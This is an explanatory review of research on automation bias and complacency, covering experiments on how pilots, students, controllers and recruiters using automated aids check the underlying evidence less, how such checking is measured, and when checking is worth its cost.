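# How automated aids draw attention away from the underlying evidence

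## What does it mean for an aid to draw attention away from the evidence?

An automated aid is a system that gives a person an alert, a mark on an image, a diagnosis, a recommendation or a written answer. Pilots have aids that announce engine faults, radiologists have software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, and AI search engines answer questions with a paragraph of text. In each case, the person could also look directly at the material behind the output, such as gauges, images, records or documents. This material is the underlying evidence, which engineers often call raw data. Psychologists have studied for more than three decades how people who have an automated aid may look less at the underlying evidence and so fail to notice when the aid is wrong.

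Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the clearest demonstrations in 1999. Eighty undergraduates flew a crude simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, half of them with an aid. Skitka described the screen in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this line of research. One quarter held a continuous tracking task, in which the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. Another quarter held a map, on which the aircraft passed coloured waypoints that each required a button press. The third quarter held gauges. When a pointer drifted into a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge returned to normal by itself. In the last quarter, students with the aid saw messages that announced each event and recommended a response.

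The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give bad advice, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students faced 100 events in a little over an hour of flying. The aid displayed nothing for six of them, and for another six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

On average, students without the aid missed 0.18 of the six unannounced events and caught about 97%, while students with the aid missed 2.44 and caught 59%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's catch rate as 65%, which does not match her own average. The 41% miss rate in Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the study, does match.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

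Students still did better overall with the aid. On the 88 events where it worked, students who had it made about eleven more correct responses than students who did not. They lost about two on the events it did not announce and about four on those where it gave wrong instructions, which left them five ahead. At those rates, an aid with the same mix of faults would have to fail on roughly one event in five before people did better without it, provided they kept using it the same way. So relying on a good aid is not obviously foolish, and researchers still dispute how much checking is enough.

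### Complacency and automation bias

A person makes an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice from the aid.

Neither error counts as a sign of automation bias unless the person could have known better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes this part of the definition. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but has made a different kind of mistake if nothing contradicts the instruction. The test is whether someone with the expertise the job requires could have recognised the contradiction, excluding evidence that poor design or an unreasonable workload puts out of practical reach. Skitka's gauges easily meet this test, because they were on the same screen as the aid's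 messages and the students knew the gauges were accurate.

Researchers have two names for the lapse behind these errors, complacency and automation bias, which come from separate lines of research. Complacency means checking an automated system less than some stated standard requires. A common standard is people's performance under manual control, so detecting fewer malfunctions when a machine does the job than when they do it themselves is a sign of complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself.

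Recent definitions of automation bias differ in scope. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, add that users discount contradictory information. Because people can only discount information they have seen, this narrower definition, taken literally, excludes those who never looked, such as a student who did not check a gauge.

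Jovchevski and colleagues address this by dividing automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, the person follows the aid without consulting the available evidence. In the strong form, the person attends to evidence that contradicts the aid and follows the aid anyway. Complacency and automation bias overlap in the weak form. A student who presses a button when instructed to, without looking at the gauge, has checked too little, which is complacency, and has let the message replace a search, which is automation bias. The strong form may involve no complacency at all, since the person did check the evidence but still followed the aid. Skitka's data cannot separate these cases, because her group recorded button presses, tracking accuracy and questionnaire answers, and a student who never looked at the gauge leaves the same record as one who looked and pressed the button anyway.

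The two lapses also seem to need somewhat different conditions. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as the joystick and the gauges did. Automation bias does not seem to need that competition. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias among people with a single task, such as interpreting a computer-read electrocardiogram.

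### Capture and reduced sampling

An aid "drawing attention away" from the evidence can mean two things, which writers often conflate. The first is attentional capture, in which a conspicuous signal attracts a person's attention whether or not they intend to attend to it, as when a message lights up in the corner of the screen and the user looks at it. The second is a drop in verification sampling, the practice of looking at or opening the underlying evidence to check the aid. This drop can happen without a conspicuous signal, because users come to expect that the aid will alert them to anything important and stop checking the gauges.

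Capture is momentary and requires an output from the aid, whereas reduced sampling is a habit that can persist while the display is blank. The omission errors in Skitka's experiment point towards reduced sampling, because on those six events the aid displayed nothing that could have captured anyone's attention. A student might have looked at a message about an earlier event for a little too long, but with 100 events spread over more than an hour, this could hardly account for a miss rate of 41%. The commission errors fit either account. A new message may have drawn the student's eyes and prompted a button press before the student looked at the gauge, or the student may have stopped checking messages against the gauge some time before.

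An aid can also capture attention without reducing sampling. An alarm that sends a pilot straight to the right instrument captures attention and increases checking. Whether a conspicuous output harms or helps depends on where the person looks next and what they leave unwatched in the meantime.

If the aid freed students' attention from the gauges, that attention should have gone somewhere else. It doesn't seem to have gone to the joystick task, since students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it. They also didn't rate the work as any easier. They may have watched the message area or let their minds wander, but we can't tell without a record of where they looked.

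The same uncertainty applies to a better-known result with professional pilots. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. An urgent warning may well capture attention, but the shutdowns alone do not show whether the pilots looked at the other indicators first.

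Even studies that record gaze measure attention imperfectly, because people do not always attend to what they are looking at. Psychologists call the place where the eyes point overt attention, and what the mind is processing covert attention. The two usually coincide, but a student looking at the joystick target may notice at the edge of vision that a gauge's pointer has moved into the red, or may look at the gauge while thinking about the target. Eye trackers record fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one place, and software logs record which documents a person opened. Both measure overt attention. A student who never fixated a gauge probably did not check it, but one who did may still not have registered what it showed, which researchers call looking without seeing.

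### From a mental shortcut to a model of attention

In 1996, Mosier and Skitka described automation bias as a way of making decisions, in which people use an aid's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort, and "do what the message recommends" is a very good one as long as the messages are usually right. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, repeated the 1996 wording and applied the term "automation bias" to the omission and commission errors that result. The idea drew on a wider theory in psychology that people are "cognitive misers" who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can get away with.

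The phrase is ambiguous in a way that later work had to sort out. "Seeking" refers to where people look and "processing" to what they do with what they find, and an aid could replace either one without affecting the other.

Research on complacency, meanwhile, had focused on people who monitor automatic systems, and it had been about attention from the start. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and found that the two share several features, including that both affect novices and experts. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and automation bias occurs in teams as well as in people working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both, and they proposed a single model of how they arise.

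The model begins with "complacency potential", a person's readiness to treat a particular aid with less than full vigilance. This is a disposition, not yet a behaviour. It depends on how reliable and consistent the aid is, how the person's past dealings with it have gone, and the person's own characteristics, including general attitudes to technology.

Circumstances then turn the disposition into an attentional bias. A user with one task and plenty of time may check a trusted aid anyway. If the same user also has to operate a joystick continuously, or is working a long shift, the checks are the natural thing to drop. The user may then look at the raw data less often, or look at it but take in less.

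The student then loses situation awareness, a working knowledge of what state the system is in and where it is heading. He no longer knows what the gauges read, only what the aid last displayed about them.

In the model, the same lapse in attention has different consequences depending on whether the aid is working. If it is, the lapse does no harm, because the aid's output agrees with the gauges and the student presses the right button. If the aid has failed, the student makes an omission or commission error. Errors therefore can't reveal the lapse while the aid performs well, which is one reason researchers wanted to measure directly where people look.

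These outcomes feed back into complacency potential in two ways. The first is a positive feedback loop, in which each skipped check that causes no trouble makes checking seem a little less necessary. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this to "learned carelessness", where people who drop a precaution and come to no harm conclude that they never needed it. The second is a negative feedback loop, in which the user notices a failure, trusts the aid less and starts checking more again.

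The carelessness loop gets more chances to operate than the corrective loop. In Skitka's experiment, 88 of the 100 events went as the aid announced them, and each of those could reinforce carelessness. The corrective loop could operate only when the student noticed one of the aid's failures, of which there were at most twelve. A student who had stopped watching the gauges would usually not notice that the aid had missed something, because the pointer went back to normal after ten seconds and left no trace. People who check less therefore discover fewer of the aid's mistakes, which makes checking seem less necessary.

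In the same experiment, the aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply trust an aid too much. After the session, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had actually announced 94%, yet they still failed to catch the events it missed. The students who made the most errors tended to be those who thought that the aid made them more accurate, and those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map (the correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.66). Since they answered these questions after the flights, some may only have been describing what they had just done. Still, the results suggest that complacency potential is not the same as a high opinion of the aid's reliability, since a person can know that an aid makes mistakes and still behave as though watching the gauges were the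 aid's job.

Parasuraman and Manzey limit their model to cases of automation bias that involve attention. The model doesn't cover someone who reads the gauge, understands it and decides that the aid must be more accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that Parasuraman and Manzey also found little evidence on whether commission errors come from giving the aid too much weight or from neglecting evidence that the person had looked at.

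Explanations that do not involve attention include deference to the computer as an authority, the wish to save effort, and the feeling that responsibility is shared with the machine. A recent experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe shows how hard it can be to tell these causes from attentional ones. The 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they held favourable attitudes to AI. The extra work may have deterred people who had looked at the evidence and seen the mistake, or it may have led people to look less hard for mistakes they would then have to fix.

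## How is checking measured, and how much of it is enough?

Researchers measure checking by recording where people look, what they open and how long they take to accept the aid's output. These records sometimes include checks that people did not really make or omit ones that they did. Even with a perfect record, judging whether someone checked too little requires knowing how much checking the situation called for, and researchers disagree about how to work that out.

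### What the measures record

An eye tracker films the eye and calculates, many times a second, where on the screen the person is looking. Researchers draw a boundary around each gauge and compute how often the gaze enters it (the glance rate), what share of the time the gaze spends there (the dwell time), and how long an average visit lasts (the glance duration). A scan has no separate gauges, so researchers who study radiologists may instead measure the share of the image that came within a set distance of any fixation (the area covered).

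The measured amount of checking depends on what counts as a look. In an experiment that Eisma describes in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (2021), 86 students watched six dials on a screen and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. A look at a dial had to fall within a boundary about a third wider than the dial and last at least 40 milliseconds. The time minimum excluded a gaze sweeping across one dial on its way to another. A longer minimum would have produced fewer looks from the same eye movements.

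Frequent or long looks are also hard to interpret. Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings. They took the number of fixations on an instrument as a sign of its importance, and the length of those fixations as a sign of how hard it was to read. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, later suggested that the pilots may have looked often at some instruments simply because the pointers moved fast. Fitts had not recorded what the instruments showed, so nobody could test this. In studies of automated aids, too, people may look at a gauge for a long time because they are checking it carefully or only because it is hard to read.

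Eye movements are an imperfect measure of checking because people can look at something without seeing it, or see it without looking directly at it. In a pilot run with larger dials, Eisma found that a participant could do the space-bar task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen. People can follow a large, simple gauge at the edge of their vision, so a lack of fixations on it is weak evidence that they didn't check it. It is much stronger evidence for a page of small print, which people can't read without looking directly at it.

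Click-to-reveal displays avoid the problem of peripheral vision by hiding each reading until the user clicks on it, so the software records exactly what the user could have seen. Access logs record which documents and records a person opened, and studies of AI search count clicks on the links that accompany an answer. But a person may open a document without reading it, or may think critically about an answer without opening anything, because they know the subject, remember the document, or notice that the answer contradicts itself.

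Clicking also takes more effort than moving the eyes, which may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Eisma describes experiments by Michael Fleetwood in which a brief wait for each new dial affected how long people looked at the dials. A click-to-reveal study may therefore find less checking than the same people would do with all the gauges in view.

The easiest measure to collect is verification time, the interval between the aid's output and the user's decision. This interval includes anything else the user did, so a slow decision may reflect a careful check, a second task or wandering attention.

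### The AutoCAMS simulation

Much of what researchers know about checking comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation that Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin built so that they could count checks. The user supervises a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A red light then comes on and a timer starts. An aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis and carries out the repair if the user confirms it.

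Several faults have similar symptoms, and the user can tell them apart only by comparing particular readings, such as tank levels, flow rates and each subsystem's history graph. The screen hides these readings, and clicking a tank, flow meter or graph shows only that reading, for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the user must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon as soon as it appears, about twice a minute.

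*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives the fullest account of how checking is measured. Its 88 participants, all engineering students, first spent about four hours learning to use the system and to find and repair seven faults without the aid. They had to pass a test before taking part, so they were able to check the aid's diagnoses. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it.

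For each fault, the experimenters knew which readings a user would need to verify the diagnosis completely. They counted how many of these the student opened between the red light and the decision. If a diagnosis takes four readings to verify and a student opens three, the score is 75%. They also recorded verification time, and the two measures sometimes gave different results. Students who had experienced an early failure of the aid opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%, but the groups did not differ significantly in time.

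The score still gives a student no credit for remembering what the oxygen tank showed just before the red light came on, and it gives full marks to a student who opened every reading without paying attention. To address the second problem, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's last diagnosis, which was wrong. They then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. These questions test what the student took in, although a student might have understood a reading and forgotten it before being asked.

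### Could rarely checking be the right choice?

In 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were calling people complacent without first establishing how much they should have checked. They also warned that the word blames the operator, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

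*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) presents their argument that missed signals do not prove complacency, because even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and the user's other duties justify a look only every twenty seconds. The user will miss half the faults while doing everything right. Complacency therefore has to mean looking less often than an ideal observer would, so researchers need to work out how often that observer would look. Moray later called people who look more often than the ideal observer "sceptical" and those who look about as often "eutectic".

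A miss doesn't necessarily show that someone relied on an aid. The students in Eisma's study had no aid and no task other than watching the dials, but they pressed the space bar within half a second of a crossing only about half the time.

John Senders had offered one account of the ideal observer in the 1960s. He started from a theorem in signal processing, which says that to reconstruct a fluctuating signal you must sample it at least twice as often as its fastest fluctuation. If the fastest wobble of a pointer takes two seconds, you need to look at it every second. Senders predicted that people would look at each gauge in proportion to how fast it changes. He had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and found that

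looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44 × W,

where W is the frequency of the pointer's fastest fluctuation, in cycles per second. The slope was a little steeper than the theorem's 2.

With six dials, Senders found a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61 × W, and Eisma's replication with modern equipment produced nearly the same one. By Senders's formula, people looked at the slowest dial (W = 0.03) about 0.20 times a second, when the theorem required only 0.06. They looked at the fastest (W = 0.48) about 0.47 times a second, when it required 0.96. Senders suggested that people forget what a slow dial showed and look again to refresh their memory. He also suggested that they read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which halves the number of looks they need. On that assumption, the fastest dial required 0.48 looks a second, almost exactly the rate Senders found.

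People also time their checks by the pointer's position rather than looking at fixed intervals. Eisma found that they were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. An ideal observer would do something similar, since a pointer far from the line is unlikely to cross it in the next second.

How often someone must check an automated system to catch a fault depends on how long the fault stays visible, not on how rarely it occurs. If a gauge goes wrong once a day for ten seconds, anyone who must catch the fault has to look every ten seconds. The rarity of the fault affects only whether that much checking is worthwhile. A reliable system can therefore require frequent checks, unlike a slow dial, which needs only an occasional look.

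Senders's theorem can't settle that, because it leaves out the drawbacks of looking. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, included them in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970). Information from the last look gradually goes out of date, and the supervisor should look again when the expected benefit of fresh information outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. One drawback is that the supervisor neglects everything else while looking. In a model by Jaime Carbonell that Eisma describes, each look at one instrument postpones a look at the others, and the risk from an unwatched instrument grows with the time since it was last checked.

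The effort of moving the eyes also seems to affect where people look. When Eisma placed the fast dials in the middle of the screen, people's looks followed the speed of the pointers fairly closely, with a slope of 1.00. With the fast dials in the corners, the slope fell to 0.44. Eisma adds that nobody had tested Sheridan's own model with eye tracking.

### When a check is worth making

The trade-off is easiest to see with an aid that gives one answer at a time. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and catches 90% of errors. An error adds 100 minutes of later work if missed and none if caught. Let p be the share of the aid's answers that are wrong.

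The expected loss per answer is 100p minutes without a check. Checking changes this to 1 + 10p minutes, because the user always spends one minute on the check and still misses a tenth of the errors. Checking saves time on average when 1 + 10p is less than 100p, or when p is greater than 1/90 (about 1.1%).

If the aid is wrong 2% of the time, a user who never checks loses an average of 2 minutes per answer and a user who always checks loses 1.2, so checking saves 0.8 minutes. If the aid is wrong 0.5% of the time, the user who never checks loses 0.5 minutes and the user who always checks loses 1.05, so checking wastes 0.55 minutes per answer even though it catches most of the errors. Someone who later examines an error missed by the user who never checks may well call that user complacent, even though not checking lost less time on average.

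The error rate above which checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. If an uncaught error wastes 10,000 minutes, a one-minute check is worthwhile whenever the aid is wrong more than once in 9,000 answers. The threshold also depends on how well the user checks. If an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes, a user who opens the evidence but takes in little of it, and so catches only 45% of errors, gains from checking only when the aid is wrong more than 2.2% of the time. The person who spends the minute is often not the person who bears the loss, so a hurried doctor may skip a check that is well worth making for the patient.

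Users can often do better than either rule by checking selectively. Suppose the aid is wrong 2% of the time overall, but 15.5% of the time on a risky tenth of its answers and 0.5% of the time on the rest. A user who can recognise the risky answers and checks only those loses about 0.7 minutes per answer, compared with 1.2 for checking everything. Economists study such choices as rational inattention, the idea that people direct their limited attention where they expect it to be worth most.

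All of this assumes that the user knows the aid's error rate, which is a strong assumption. An aid that is wrong 2% of the time will give twenty correct answers in a row about two times in three. It takes about 150 correct answers in a row before a 2% error rate starts to look implausible, and the user must check those answers to know that they were correct. So some early checks are worth making to learn how reliable the aid is, even if the errors they catch wouldn't justify the effort. A user who stops checking after a short run of correct answers may be guessing at the aid's reliability, in which case the calculation doesn't justify stopping.

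### Does the AutoCAMS benchmark answer the objection?

Parasuraman and Manzey replied to Moray and Inagaki that AutoCAMS provides the missing benchmark for how much checking is enough. The experimenters know which readings each diagnosis requires, so users who open fewer of them have checked less than the optimum, and their checking can't be explained as rational.

A reading can be required for full verification without being worth opening, which the reply overlooks. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair leaves the alarm red, and the user must control the subsystem by hand until a correct repair, which takes 60 seconds, is complete. Suppose that finding the right fault takes another minute, so a mistake adds two minutes, and that a full check takes 20 seconds and always reveals a wrong diagnosis. Checking then saves time only if more than one diagnosis in six is wrong. In Reichenbach and colleagues'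 experiment, the students who had the longest run of correct diagnoses met one wrong diagnosis in 21. With the times above, of which only the repair time is real, they would have finished sooner by confirming every diagnosis without checking, even though full verification would still require the same readings.

The instructions give Parasuraman and Manzey a better argument. The experimenters had told the students to cross-check every diagnosis, which implied that the check was worth the time. On a real spacecraft it would be, since an error in the oxygen supply could do far more harm than losing two minutes. A student who skipped readings therefore fell short of a stated standard, which is enough to count as complacency. Skipping them wasn't necessarily a bad choice for the student, who may have cared less about an imaginary crew than the instructions suggested.

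The pattern of clicks could also help show whether students skip readings through a lapse or a deliberate choice. If only the full set of readings can distinguish two faults, a student who opens most of them has done much of the checking without finding out which fault is present. A student who had decided that checking was not worth the effort would more sensibly open none. Partial checks therefore look more like a lapse than a choice, unless the readings the student opened were enough to rule out the most likely mistakes.

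### Calculating an optimum

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to meet Moray and Inagaki's demand by computing how an ideal observer would behave. They used a flight simulation much like Skitka's, with three tasks. The user kept an aircraft on target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and watched four engine gauges. An automated system corrected most of the abnormal readings, and the user had ten seconds to correct each of the others.

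To find out how much each task suffered from inattention, they had people look at one task's window at fixed intervals, with a metronome to set the pace. They recorded the share of failures missed, or the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel was out of bounds. From these results they fitted a cost curve for each task, running from 1 (complete failure) for a person who never looks to 0 for a person who looks once a second. If x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the joystick task and the fuel, the ideal observer minimises

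C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), subject to x + y + z ≤ 1,

because a person can look at only one window at a time and each look takes about a second. The solution was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

Bagheri and Jamieson then compared this optimum with the eye movements of 24 people who had used the simulation for two hours in an earlier study. The automation corrected a constant 87.5% of the malfunctions for some people, a constant 56.25% for others, and alternated between the two rates for the rest. People with the consistently reliable automation looked at the gauges less than the others, missed more of its failures, and were further from the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain this poor performance, because complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system. The group's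 monitoring became worse only over the first three ten-minute blocks and then improved, and by the eighth block it was about as efficient as everyone else's.

Bagheri and Jamieson's benchmark has a weakness that bears on Moray and Inagaki's objection. The optimum came out almost the same for reliable and unreliable automation, largely because they measured harm as the percentage of failures missed. Missing both failures in a block with reliable automation therefore counted as much as missing all seven in a block with unreliable automation. If each missed failure did the same harm, missing them all would do three and a half times as much harm with the unreliable system, and a sensible person would watch it more closely. The people who looked less at the reliable system may therefore have been closer to the right amount than the model implies. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that they included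 the downside of "looking for nothing" only indirectly, as the chance of missing something elsewhere. They also assumed that people look at regular intervals, which Eisma's students did not do.

According to the model, a person who looked at the gauges at the optimal rate would catch almost all the malfunctions without any automation and still do well at the other two tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore questioned whether the gauges in the simulation needed automating at all.

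## Do people look at less of the evidence when they have an aid?

The best-known experiment on complacency recorded how many of an automated system's failures people caught, but not where they looked. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993) used the flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson later analysed. People operated a joystick and managed fuel tanks while watching engine gauges for faults that the automated system had missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low for another. The first group caught 33% of the system's failures, and the second caught 82%.

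Half of the constant group had the high reliability rate throughout and half had the low one, so on average their automation was about as reliable as the alternating kind. Its steadiness seems to be what mattered. A system whose reliability keeps rising and falling regularly reminds people that it can fail.

When Parasuraman and his colleagues removed the joystick and fuel-tank tasks, people caught nearly all the failures, even when the aid's reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy enough to see for anyone watching the gauges, so people doing all three tasks had probably been looking at something else.

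It is reasonable to infer from missed failures that people looked at the gauges less often, but the misses can't confirm it, since people with three jobs might have looked as often as before and taken in less. To find out whether an aid reduces looking, researchers have to record what people look at, ideally both with and without the aid.

### Eye movements in the control room and the cockpit

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, came closest to this comparison. They tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed scheme in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. An aid warned the controllers about pairs of aircraft heading for a conflict. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental work. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting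 one particular conflict without it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review also reports, from eye-movement data, that controllers who missed the conflict had fixated the radar display less often with the aid than without it. This evidence is unusually direct because the participants were professionals who used the same display in both conditions. But it covers only the controllers who missed the conflict, whom the researchers could identify only afterwards, so it doesn't show how much a typical controller's scanning changed.

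An aid with its own display also takes some time away from looking at the evidence. A controller can't look at the radar while reading a list of predicted conflicts, so even one who checked every entry would unavoidably have slightly fewer radar fixations. The drop matters when it leaves the controller looking at the radar too rarely to notice a conflict that the aid has missed.

Airline pilots showed a different pattern in an eye-tracking study by Nadine Sarter and colleagues. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with several events designed to test how well they kept track of the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the labels that show the autopilot's mode, which determines, for example, whether the aircraft will level off at a chosen altitude or keep descending. They often failed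 to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or to notice when the autopilot changed mode by itself.

These pilots still watched the raw data but neglected information about what the automation would do next. By the time a wrong mode shows up in the altitude, the aircraft may already be in the wrong place. All the pilots flew with the automation on, so we can't say whether they would have watched speed and altitude even more closely when flying by hand. They also sometimes looked at a mode label without working out what it implied. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this as a case of looking without seeing.

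### How many readings do people skip?

The Berlin experiments with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system in which users click to reveal each reading, give the most precise figures. They compare the readings people opened with those needed for a complete check, not with those the same people would have opened without an aid. But people without the aid have to open readings to find the fault at all, so a large shortfall probably means that people relied on the aid's diagnosis instead of opening some of those readings.

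*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the largest shortfall. The study analysed 23 engineering students who had first learned to diagnose faults by hand. They then worked with a diagnostic aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed 11 of them correctly, displayed nothing for two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

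The experimenters had told the students to cross-check the aid's diagnoses, but over the first nine faults, all of which the aid got right, the students opened an average of 60% of the readings relevant to checking each diagnosis. This percentage did not fall significantly over the nine faults. If the students had learned to be careless, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model suggests, they had mostly done so before the test began, perhaps during the practice session, where every diagnosis the aid displayed was also correct.

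When the wrong diagnosis came, 17 of the 23 students (74%) followed it. (Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives 18 of 24, which would include a student whom Bahner and colleagues had excluded for not following the instructions.) About 80% of those who followed it had left some of the necessary readings unopened. Over the first nine faults, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, against 89% for those who rejected it. The overall average of 60% combines these two very different groups.

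A later experiment found much more checking. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave three versions of the aid to 42 students and had another 14 work without one. Over two hours in which the aid's diagnoses were correct, students with an aid opened 93.5% of the readings strictly required to check them. Students opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful for a check but not essential. So people did look at less of the evidence, but most of what they skipped was not essential for checking the aid.

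The counting method may explain some of the gap between 60% and 93.5%, since the earlier score covered all the "relevant" readings. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the two groups of students may have interpreted the instructions differently.

Students also skipped more steps when the check was more laborious. They completed 97.6% of the steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when a check took three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to decide between two possible faults. Students with the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis, were the most likely to cut the hardest checks short. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the interventions, so they had not ruled out either fault.

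These reductions are small, and in this experiment the aid harmed people's conclusions far more than it reduced how much of the evidence they opened. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The number of readings opened does not explain this, since most of the 18 had opened everything they needed.

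### Checking a hiring dashboard

People who use an aid in an office may have no second task, yet some still skip the evidence. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, the participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

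The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. The opening screen showed the ratings and a few keywords from each CV, and participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' pages. Software logged every click, the number of pages visited and the time spent on them.

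Participants visited an average of seven to nine of these pages for each job. The standard deviations were around four pages, almost as large as they could be if each of the ten applicants' pages counted once. This much variation would be expected if most people opened nearly every page and a minority opened hardly any. In that case, almost nobody in the experiment checked about 80% of the evidence, even though that was roughly the average.

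Participants who spent more time on the applicants' pages, or opened more of them, chose more of the suitable applicants. The correlations were moderate, ranging from 0.28 to 0.49. Checking may have led to better choices, or participants who took the task seriously may have both checked more and thought harder about what they read.

Kupfer and colleagues warned some participants that similar systems had made errors and told them to verify the ratings. For the first job, these participants visited an average of 15.2 of the more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 for those given only basic instructions, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. Reading more pages may have helped little because participants could find the planted errors without reading everything, and every group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants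 on average.

People in the experiment differed greatly in how much they checked. But everyone had the dashboard, so the experiment can't show that the dashboard made them check less than they would have with a plain stack of applications.

### Before and after the first failure

Bahner and colleagues also tested whether people check more after seeing the aid fail. Half the students practised with an aid that failed to announce two of the ten faults they met. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter went through the list with them afterwards, so they all learned about the failures. The other half practised with an aid that made no mistakes. The experimenters told both groups that the aid might fail.

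The students who had experienced the aid's failures during practice checked more readings while nothing seemed to be wrong. In the two minutes before each fault, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the students who had only been told that the aid could fail. When the aid first failed to report a real fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures did not respond before a cabin reading had gone far out of range, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures.

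Three faults later, the aid again failed to signal a fault. This time, 22% of the students whose practice had included no aid failures missed it, against 18% of the others. A single failure during the test had nearly eliminated the difference between the groups, which the warning had not done.

Students who had seen the aid miss faults checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than other students, and they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often. In an earlier Berlin experiment, students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they opened no more readings than other students during quiet periods, when the only risk was that the aid would fail to raise an alarm. People evidently adjust their trust in each of an aid's functions separately. They can watch closely for a kind of mistake they have experienced and remain vulnerable to another kind they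 have only been warned about.

That earlier experiment had 24 participants, and Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of them followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with about three quarters in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. Practice with wrong diagnoses could explain part of the difference, since half the students in the earlier experiment had it and nobody in the later one did, but not all of it. Even if all five errors came from the 12 or so students without that practice, their error rate would be about 42%. With groups this small, much of the remaining difference could be chance.

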